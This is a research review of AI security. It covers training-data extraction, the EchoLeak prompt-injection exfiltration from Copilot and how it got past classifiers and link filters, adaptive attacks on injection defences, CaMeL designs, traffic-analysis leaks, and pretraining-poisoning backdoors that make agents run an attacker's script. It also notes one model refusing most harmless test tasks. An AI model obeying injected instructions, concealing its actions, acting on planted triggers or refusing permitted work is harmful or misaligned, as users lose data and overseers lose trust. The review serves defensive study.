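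Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, looked for passages that ordinary extraction narrowly misses. Ordinary extraction takes the token the model ranks most likely at each step. If the model has memorised a nine-digit number but ranks one of the digits second, the attacker gets a wrong number. They tested Pythia-6.9b, an open research model, on the last ten tokens of passages from its training data. The top-ranked tokens were all correct for 10.5% of passages, exactly one was wrong for another 8.2%, and two were wrong for 10.6%.

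To repair such near misses, they used membership inference during extraction. At each step, they compared the model's probabilities with those of a much smaller model, which had presumably memorised less. If the large model gives a token a much higher probability than the small one does, the token probably comes from the training data. This method recovered 9.1% of the passages with one wrong token, but only 0.2% of those with two.

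Chen and Shokri describe all the remaining 89.5% of passages as partially memorised, which seems far too generous. This category includes passages where the model got most of the ten tokens wrong, and any decent model can guess a few tokens of a text it has never seen. They also use ten-token endings without a baseline of unseen text. In a similar set-up, about a quarter of OLMo's successes were probably guesses.

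The method does worse than ordinary extraction on easy passages because it sometimes replaces a token that was already right. The reported averages imply that, out of 10,000 passages, it would recover roughly 77 that ordinary extraction misses and lose about 135 that ordinary extraction gets, so an attacker would want to run both. The attacker also needs to see the model's probabilities. A provider can therefore weaken the attack by showing only the top token, though this inconveniences the few customers who use the other tokens' probabilities.

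### What developers can do about it

Before training, a developer can deduplicate the data by searching for repeated passages and keeping one copy of each. This takes computing time but probably reduces capability very little, since a model doesn't learn much from the five-hundredth copy of a page. Deduplication doesn't protect a phone number that appears only once, and it works poorly on a book that people quote, excerpt and paraphrase all over the internet. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) cites research showing that models can piece a text together from partly overlapping fragments, so searching for exact copies isn't enough. But a developer who removes everything similar will also lose some different texts that happen to use the same phrases, such as contracts.

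Output filters compare the model's answer with texts that it shouldn't reproduce and block any match. Google has one for copyrighted material, and in early runs it cut Gemini off with empty replies. Ahmed and colleagues found a way around it and could then often send hundreds of requests without triggering a filter. Filters cost companies little and probably catch a lot of accidental copying. But a filter needs a list of what to protect, and for private data that list would need guarding too. A filter is also useless once a company publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without it.

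Developers can also train a model to decline requests for long copyrighted passages. This can help, as GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue reproducing a book. But the text remains stored in the model, and later training can undo the refusals. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and Mireshghallah, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books after extra training on other writing, including public-domain text.

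Filters and refusals may not satisfy the courts either. A German court found in November 2025, in a case about song lyrics, that the memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. OpenAI has appealed. Judges in two American cases found that training can be fair use, but according to Ahmed and colleagues, the judges also noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence of copying in the models' output.

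### Differential privacy

Differential privacy comes with a mathematical guarantee, which none of the other remedies does. The idea is to train in such a way that no single record makes much difference to the resulting model:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- M is the training procedure, which makes some random choices.
- D is a set of training data, and D′ is the same set with one record added or removed.
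- M(D) is the model that comes out of training on D.
- S is any set of possible models, such as all those that would complete Alice's phone number correctly.
- Pr is the probability over the random choices in training.
- ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the odds, and e is the constant 2.718.
- δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which that limit fails.

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If a model trained without Alice's record would have a one-in-a-million chance of completing her number, a model trained with it would have at most a 7.4-in-a-million chance, plus δ. This bound holds for any attack, including ones not yet invented, and it also limits membership inference. If ε and δ were both zero, neither Alice's record nor anyone else's would affect the model, so it would learn nothing.

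Developers usually do this by limiting how much each example can change the weights and then adding random noise. The noise hides Alice's data, but it also obscures what the model should have learned from only a handful of examples.

Differential privacy's guarantee applies to one record at a time. If Alice's number appears in ten records, the factor rises from e^2 to e^20, about 485 million, and the guarantee offers practically no protection. A famous novel appears in far more than ten places. Differential privacy therefore suits medical files much better than Harry Potter, for which it works poorly unless the developer removes duplicates first.

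*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model that a Google team trained with differential privacy from start to finish, on the same mixture of data as the company's ordinary Gemma 2 models. The team warns that some developers apply differential privacy only to a late stage of training and then call the model private, although most of the training data is still exposed.

VaultGemma has 1 billion weights, and in 2025 its makers called it the largest open-weight language model yet trained privately. Llama 3.1 70B has seventy times as many. Size isn't the same as ability, but this gap gives an idea of how far private training was from the models people wanted to use. Chen and Shokri describe the usual loss of usefulness from private training as "non-negligible". *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) is about another possible drawback, that more private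 models may invent more facts.

### Whether memorisation is a choice

Some theorists think a good model has to memorise. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) starts from the observation that real datasets often have a long tail of rare cases. If a million labelled photographs of animals include 1,000 species that appear only once, a few hundred of those species will turn up again when people use the model. To recognise one of them, the model has to remember the label of the single example it saw, because no other photograph shows that species.

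*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that nobody can tell during training whether a rare example is useful or worthless, as a mislabelled photograph would be. A model therefore has to store both kinds to get close to the best possible accuracy.

Later work supports this. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a proof that, in certain learning tasks, any highly accurate learner must memorise examples that are the only ones of their kind. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation also helps a model handle new combinations of the rare things it has memorised.

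These results only weakly justify a chatbot that leaks its training data. Feldman's theory is about labels, and memorizing the label "okapi" for a strange animal is very different from storing a chapter of a novel. It is also unclear, according to the same survey, whether the results carry over to more typical datasets. None of these theorems requires a model to be able to recite 95% of *1984*, and a model can summarize the plot and quote the most famous lines without that ability.

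The books can be recovered mostly because developers chose to train on the full text of famous books, probably in many copies. Liu and Mireshghallah found that models from three companies memorise the same parts of the same books, with a correlation of at least 0.90, which suggests a common practice rather than one company's mistake. Removing the duplicates would have taken some computing time. Leaving the books out would have been a bigger sacrifice, because it would have made the models less able to answer questions about literature.

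A fact that appears only once, such as one person's address, is a more difficult case. Differential privacy would have protected it, but the largest public model trained that way in 2025 was small, so it is hard to call the method a feasible alternative for large commercial models yet.

Developers could also keep the address out of the training data and let the model look it up when somebody needs it, much as Copilot searches a company's files. A permission rule can then control who sees it, and a clerk can delete it quickly. This approach doesn't work for the general knowledge a model needs to understand the question. It also lets attackers go after the data in other ways, for instance by sending the assistant an email, because the model now retrieves that data while it runs.

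## EchoLeak: an email that made an assistant send out private data

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send a company's private data to a stranger. The stranger needed no password, and the employee who received the email didn't have to click on anything. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft gave it the official number CVE-2025-32711.

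Copilot didn't need to have memorised this data, because it looked the data up when an employee asked a question. Its permission rule worked, since Copilot opened only files that the employee could open. The data leaked after Copilot had retrieved it.

### From the inbox to a stranger's server

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack from the perspective of those who found it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) identifies which safeguard failed at each step.

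The attacker starts by emailing an employee. Microsoft had a classifier, a program trained to recognise messages that try to give orders to an AI model. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Office email is full of polite requests to gather information, so the classifier had little basis for distinguishing the attack from ordinary messages.

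The email then has to end up in one of Copilot's prompts. Many retrieval systems cut documents into chunks and turn each chunk into a point in an abstract space, where texts on similar subjects lie close together. They fetch the chunks nearest to the user's question. A short email becomes a single point, which is close to few questions. The researchers therefore wrote a very long email that repeated the same instructions under headings on everyday subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. They didn't know the details of how Copilot's search worked, but it retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

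At this stage the prompt contained the employee's question, some private files and the attacker's text. The model followed that text, picking out the most sensitive information it could find and writing it into a web address on the attacker's server. A web address can carry extra data at its end, and servers log the addresses that browsers request, so the attacker would only have to read the log.

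The employee's browser still had to request the address. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed links written in an alternative notation that puts the address on a separate line, like a footnote. The employee would have had to click such a link, so the researchers used the same notation for an image, which browsers load automatically.

Microsoft had a safeguard against this as well. Copilot's web page came with a list of sites from which the browser could load images, and the attacker's server wasn't on it. But several of Microsoft's own services were, including a part of Teams that fetches whatever address it receives. The browser asked Teams for the image, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker with the secret inside. (An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint, but it required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.)

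The email also asked its reader not to mention it, so Copilot didn't list it as a source. The employee might have noticed a broken image.

Microsoft began repairs by April and finished them in May. It made them on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from accessing external messages in some contexts.

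No one is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers did not access sensitive user data, and Ravia knew of no affected customers either. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Microsoft runs the servers.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to steal data from a commercial product. This slightly overstates what happened, since only the researchers are known to have done it. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", had already seen the same pattern in a dozen products. The newer part was that the victim only had to use Copilot normally.

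### One stream of text

Microsoft could correct the link filter and the list of approved sites like any other software. The model's tendency to follow written instructions is harder to correct, because people want language models to do that.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison blames the problem on models receiving instructions and data in a single stream of text. A developer can label the email as untrusted, but the label is just more text, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat the email accordingly. By contrast, a processor's memory management unit applies its limit to every address, regardless of the program's instructions.

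Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged one to open files for it. In Copilot, an outsider's email effectively had all the access of the employee who received it, whereas under least authority it would have had no access to the company's files.

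### Three conditions for a leak

EchoLeak needed a combination that, Willison argues, lets an attacker easily steal data from an assistant: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

| Condition | In EchoLeak | If Microsoft had removed it | What users would have lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | The employee's emails, files and chats | The model would have had no secret to put in the address | Answers about the company's own work |
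| Untrusted content | The stranger's email | The instructions would never have reached the model | Summaries of mail from customers and suppliers |
| A way out | The image request through Teams | The secret would have stayed on the employee's screen | Images and working links from other sites |

The easiest defense is to block the route by which data can leave. Willison lists more than a dozen affected products from 2023 to 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat, and says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking that route.

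It is hard to find every way data can leave a system. A tool that can load an image, call another service or show a clickable link can be used to send out stolen data. Microsoft had tried to block the route used in EchoLeak with the link filter and the approved list, but the researchers got around both.

Customers can also reopen paths for data to leak. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, encourages people to combine tools from different makers. Tools that are harmless alone may leak data together, for example if one reads private files and another loads web pages, and no vendor checks the combination. Sometimes a single tool is enough, such as one Willison describes for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It could read public bug reports, open private projects and publish changes, so a stranger could file a bug report with instructions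 telling the assistant to publish private code.

### Training and filters

Developers can also try to make the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions by training it to ignore instructions in retrieved text, screening its input with a classifier, or arranging the prompt so that the user's request stands out.

Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is a failing grade. If a filter has a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 50 different emails, at almost no cost, has a 92% chance of getting at least one through.

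The 95% may also be an overestimate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to make a model break its rules. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But designers often test a defence only against a fixed collection of old attacks, which were not made to beat that defence.

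Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. In one method, a language model suggests variations on an attack, a program scores the results, and the best variations become the starting point for the next round. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences were Spotlighting, which uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The success rate against these two was as low as 1% for fixed attacks, but above 95% for adaptive attacks in both cases.

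These attackers had a lot of computing power, and Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether someone could break the defences, not what resources that would take. A competition gives a better idea of what people can do by hand.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with $40,000 in prizes, run by the security company Gray Swan AI with government institutes and AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. They controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment. To win, they usually had to make the model take a harmful action and then give the user an answer that hid the action.

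About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, an attacker needs about 200 attempts per success at the lowest rate and about 12 at the highest. The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants don't seem to have been running out of ideas.

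Real attackers would find some of this harder, because participants could see the conversation so far, knew exactly which action they had to cause and got immediate feedback. But participants had only one turn, so they couldn't follow up on the model's reply. Most of the models ran with their reasoning turned off, and newer models have since replaced many of them.

AI companies evidently don't think they have solved the problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, lists five more rounds of the competition up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in their deployed form.

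### Keeping commands away from data

Another approach is to assume that attackers will fool the model and to limit the damage. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, does this with two models and an ordinary program between them. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison.

Suppose an employee asks her assistant to summarize the week's emails about a project and send the summary to Julie.

1. A planning model reads her request and a description of the available tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that finds the emails, has them summarized and sends the result to Julie.
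2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program. It fetches the emails and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. A separate reading model receives the emails and writes the summary. This model has no tools, so it can't send anything.
4. The interpreter keeps labels on every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the labels record where the value came from and who may read it.
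5. Before each use of a tool, a policy written in ordinary code looks at the labels and allows or refuses the action.

If one of the emails contains instructions to send the files to a stranger, the reading model may well try to follow them, but it can only write a strange summary. The plan has no step that sends anything to a stranger, and the only model that could have added one was not given the email.

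*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. Only the user's request and other trusted information can determine which actions the plan contains. Outside data may still determine which of the plan's existing branches runs, for instance if the employee asked for a meeting only when Julie is free.

The labels are meant for attacks that change the data but not the plan. If the employee had asked the assistant to send the summary to the address in the meeting notes, an attacker who could edit the notes could put in his own address. The plan would still be exactly what she asked for, so only a policy that checks whether the new recipient may read the summary could stop the email.

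EchoLeak would have been partly this kind of attack. Copilot's model could leak the secret without calling a tool, by writing an answer that the browser then displayed. Splitting the model in two would not prevent this by itself, because CaMeL's reading model could write the same answer if it received the stranger's email and the private files together. The designers would also have to treat loading an image as an action, and the policy would have to block it because the attacker's server isn't allowed to read the files.

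#### When assistants delegate

In many newer assistants, one agent takes the user's request and hands parts of it to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in such systems even if every agent uses CaMeL.

They asked such a system to send a summary of some job applicants to Julie on Slack, and hid an instruction in the applicant database. The main agent's planning model never received that instruction. But the main agent put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages, and that agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted. The second model then added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

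The remedy, called multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two separate inputs. One is for instructions, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool's output out of it. The other is for data, which the planning model can refer to by name but can't read.

They tested both versions on 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, Slack and travel, and on 949 cases per model in which the data contained an attack. They set no policies, so the results show only the effect of protecting the plan. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL.

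| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

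No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. (Fable 5's scores for completed tasks are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test.)

GPT-5.5 completed 13 fewer tasks in every hundred with CaMeL and 21 fewer with multi-CaMeL. On a different set of 112 tasks about industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score from 87.5% to 82.1% and Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.0%. Peters-Gill and colleagues think that stronger models cope better with the restrictions. This looks right for multi-CaMeL, but with ordinary CaMeL on the industrial tasks, Fable 5's score fell more than that of the much older GPT-4.1.

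CaMeL's security and most of its failures both come from requiring the planning model to write the whole plan before any model has read the data. If a maintenance record refers to another record, an ordinary assistant opens that one too, but CaMeL can open it only if the plan provided for it.

In this test, CaMeL had that drawback and no measured security benefit for GPT-5.5, because no attack succeeded against the model even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may only reflect the fixed attacks in the test. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom also designed CaMeL, had already shown that a zero success rate can be misleading. The main argument for CaMeL is that its guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks researchers try.

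The guarantee depends on CaMeL's interpreter, which has known gaps. If a program changes a value only when an untrusted condition holds, the value can reveal whether the condition held, but the interpreter sometimes still labels the value as trusted. This mistake is in ordinary code, so programmers can look for it and fix it.

### What the size of a packet reveals

CaMeL and the filters protect against people who send something to the model, but an eavesdropper doesn't need to send anything. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both at Microsoft, showed in *Whisper Leak* that someone who only watches a chatbot's encrypted traffic can often tell what a conversation is about. The eavesdropper could be an internet provider, a government or a person on the same café Wi-Fi.

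Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing it, which is called streaming. Encryption hides the text of each piece but not its length:

size of the encrypted piece = size of the original piece + a constant

If the constant were 60 bytes, packets of 62, 65 and 61 bytes would contain pieces of 2, 5 and 1 bytes. The time between packets also varies with the text, so an answer about money laundering leaves a different pattern of sizes and times from one about rainbows. This doesn't break the encryption, which wasn't designed to hide lengths.

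To test this, McDonald and Bar Or used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They asked 28 models each version 100 times and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained programs to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timing, and tested them on versions of the question they had held back.

For 17 of the 28 models, the best program found 20% of the conversations about money laundering without a false alarm, and for eight models it found half. McDonald and Bar Or project from this that an eavesdropper could pick out one such conversation among 10,000 others without a false alarm.

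That projection is fragile because the published percentages imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated questions. One false alarm among them would mean a rate of more than four per 10,000, and would have cut precision at the 20% level from 100% to below 5%. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution. They also tested only one topic, and used single questions rather than longer chats, which they expect would make the attack easier.

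They tried several fixes and measured each with a score that reaches 100% when a program finds every target conversation and raises no false alarms.

- **Random padding** adds text of random length to each piece. It lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9% for Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, at the cost of a little extra data.
- **Batching** sends several tokens at once, so the answer appears in jerks. With five tokens at a time, it removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only went from 98.2% to 94.8%.
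- **Fake packets** keep the answer flowing smoothly but double or triple the traffic. They lowered the score for the same model from 98.1% to 93.3%.

A score of 93% is still high, but the target topic is so rare in real traffic that even a small loss of accuracy produces many false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes the attack impractical with current methods. A provider could get stronger protection by sending packets of equal size at a constant rate, but this would slow answers and add much more traffic.

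McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes, while some others had declined or never replied.

Streaming is a design choice that companies make so that people don't have to wait at an empty screen. A provider could instead send the whole answer at once, but an eavesdropper would still see its total length and how long it took, which sometimes reveals things like the language of a translation.

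### What can be safe around a gullible model

Showing Copilot's answers as text, with no outside images or live links, would have prevented the EchoLeak leak without a better model. Even if the model had followed every instruction in the email, the secret would have stayed on the screen of an employee who was allowed to see it. Copilot would have been somewhat less convenient to use, but that would probably have been less of a burden than repeatedly repairing the filters.

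Leaks are harder to prevent when an assistant has to send messages. An assistant that answers customers' emails needs to use private data, read untrusted content and send replies. CaMeL with well-chosen policies can limit where the data goes, but the company has to write those policies and accept that the assistant will fail at more tasks. This is probably worth it for a bank's payments, but it may not be for someone who uses an assistant to plan holidays.

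Blocking every route by which data could leave also doesn't prevent sabotage. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an employee asks which of her emails are urgent, and a fake marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No data leaves the company, but she misses the deadline. CaMeL could stop the assistant from marking the message as read if that wasn't in the plan, but it couldn't stop the reading model from leaving the message out of the summary.

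The guarantee protects even less when a user wants the assistant to follow instructions in a document. If an employee says "do whatever Jim's email asks", nobody can write the plan without reading the email. A policy can still forbid certain actions, such as payments to new accounts. But whoever wrote the email, possibly someone other than Jim, decides what the assistant does within those limits.

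## Backdoors planted through poisoned training text

An email like the one in EchoLeak has to reach an assistant that is already in use. An attacker can also start much earlier, by publishing text that a developer will later collect and train a model on. Adding material to training data to change what a model learns is called poisoning. If it works, the model has a backdoor, and the trigger makes it produce the payload, the behaviour the attacker chose.

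Pretraining is the easiest stage for an outsider to poison. It is the first and longest part of training and uses an enormous collection of web pages, and anyone can publish a web page. Developers then train the model further on much smaller sets of examples, which outsiders can't easily tamper with because developers usually write or select the examples themselves. The danger depends on how much of an outsider's text ends up in the pretraining data and how much an attack needs.

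### Getting text into a training set

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to poison training data collected from the web. The first is to buy expired domains whose addresses are listed in a dataset. In 2023, control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned pictures, cost $60 a year. The researchers bought a few such domains, served no images from them and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a simulation, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and got the resulting model to mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

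The second attack is on Wikipedia. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the site, and the copying program goes through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. An attacker who edited the article shortly before then would get the edit into the copy, even if an editor soon removed it from the live site. Without making any edits, Carlini's team estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned this way, assuming that Wikipedia didn't block the attacker's accounts.

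They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the first attack on two of the image datasets, and found none.

Wikipedia is only a tiny part of a modern training set. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They studied comment sections, which let strangers write on pages they don't own. For a comment to end up in the training data, the page must have a comment section, the comment must survive when software turns the page into plain text, and the page must pass the developer's filters for language and quality:

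P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who tried pages at random would succeed about once in 750 attempts. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. On pages that have one, about one attempt in 25 would succeed. Graf and colleagues simulated this on stored pages and posted nothing on real websites, where spam protection might stop many of the comments. They tested only one set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter.

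### 250 documents and a lot of gibberish

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would need to plant more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models grew. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions.

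They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens per weight. For each of these eight combinations of size and data amount, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data, and ran each setup three times.

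Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real text, followed by a trigger phrase and then by hundreds of random tokens. A model that learned the lesson would write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, using perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average penalty per token)

The penalty is the one that training reduces. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. For random junk, it is in the hundreds. As a control, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages both with and without the trigger. They considered text noticeably worse if its perplexity rose by 50.

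With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

The team then tested a different backdoor by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from the halfway point. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. The models mostly ignored phrases that only resembled the trigger.

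They also poisoned the later training of finished models. Llama 3.1 8B learned to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples this took changed little as the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Across the same range of training set sizes, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch to German more than 80% of the time. This route would be harder for an attacker, though, because it requires influence over the people who write the examples.

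Gibberish is a nuisance that a user would notice immediately. Souly and colleagues say that they did not put their poisoned models through realistic later training, and that more complex payloads might need more data. In its own account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code.

### Agents that run a stranger's command

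A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a payload that could do real damage. They built agents that carry out a user's requests by running commands on the user's computer. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Because the attacker can change the script at any time, a single backdoor gives him lasting access to any machine where the agent encounters the trigger.

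They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison in the main runs. Everything after that was clean:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from about 144,000 examples of good answers, nearly half of them about command-line work.
2. In preference training, they learned from 9,369 pairs of answers, one safer than the other.
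3. In reinforcement learning, they practised 200 command-line tasks and got a reward for solving them.

Hu and colleagues compared two types of trigger. A rare-string trigger is a sequence of characters that doesn't occur in ordinary text. The attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page, so he still needs something like a prompt injection. An ordinary-string trigger is text that the target already uses. Hu and colleagues used a file path containing a particular company's name. People at that company would type such paths as part of their work, without the attacker sending them anything.

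They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations are fake chat transcripts where the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. Declarations look like ordinary technical documents, such as a forum answer or a programmer's note about a change, and state that the trigger calls for the payload command. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write both kinds on up to 10,000 topics and in dozens of styles, so that the models would learn the rule rather than one wording.

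To test the agents, they wrote about 1,000 new requests for each trigger and ran each request 32 times. The main attack success rate is the share of requests for which the payload appeared in at least one of the 32 attempts. The table gives the results for the 4B model with declarations, averaged over three training runs.

| After this stage | Ordinary string, at least once in 32 | Ordinary string, per attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 | Rare string, per attempt |
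|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The rates are low after pretraining because the model hasn't yet learned the chat format it needs to act as an agent. Clean fine-tuning teaches it that format, and the backdoor then starts to work.

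Demonstrations were far less effective. After the last stage, models trained on them produced the payload for 3.2% of requests with the ordinary string and for almost none with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but doesn't correct a false belief about what a situation requires. This is plausible, though they didn't test it directly.

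Counting 32 attempts makes sense for an agent that encounters the trigger all day. But if the rare string had a 1.8% chance of working on every request, at least one of 32 independent attempts would succeed for 44% of requests. The actual figure is 10.5%, so the trigger must work fairly often on a few requests and almost never on the rest.

Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary string, the final rate was 13.1% for the 0.6B model and 51.9% for the 1.7B model. However, runs using the same recipe varied a lot, and the three behind the 51.9% figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

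The controls show that the poison was responsible. Models that Hu and colleagues trained without poison never produced the payload, even when the prompt contained the trigger. After clean training, the poisoned models never produced it on 300 ordinary command-line requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string requests with the trigger removed. The poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so a developer who tested only for ability would not notice the backdoor.

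But the comparison between the two triggers isn't entirely fair. The ordinary-string requests are for setting something up, which an agent might naturally do by downloading a script. For the rare string, the researchers had excluded requests to download or install anything, so the difference in tasks may explain some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. The controls also don't include the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, so it's hard to tell how specific the backdoor is to its target. If other companies' names also trigger it, someone is more likely to discover it.

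### How many documents an attack needs

The smallest dose at which Hu and colleagues' attack still sometimes worked on the 4B model was 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the training data:

100 billion × 0.000005 = 500,000 tokens of poison

500,000 / 2,500 = 200 tokens per document

At that length, the main dose comes to about half a million documents:

100 billion × 0.001 = 100 million tokens of poison

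100 million / 200 = 500,000 documents

That is 2,000 times as many as the 250 documents that produced gibberish. With smaller doses, the attack mostly failed. In single runs with the rare string, the 4B model's final rate was 20.0% with the full dose, 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The rate was probably higher with 2,500 documents than with 50,000 because of noise. With 250 documents, the payload never appeared in any of the five combinations of model size and trigger tested.

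These results are consistent with the constant-number finding holding for harmful actions too. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed for a given behaviour stays about the same as the model and its clean data grow. That number is somewhere between 100 and 250 for gibberish, but it could be 100,000 for running a command without contradicting the finding.

In the main runs, all the models read the same amount of text with the same dose of poison, so the number of poisoned documents and their percentage never varied separately. Separating their effects would require varying the amount of clean text and finding the threshold each time. A few extra runs used different amounts of text. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the final rate was 0.6% for the 0.6B model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the 1.7B model on 40 billion, and 0.8% for the 4B model on 100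 billion. These rates show no clear pattern. Each comes from a single run, and runs of the same recipe can evidently differ by almost 60 percentage points.

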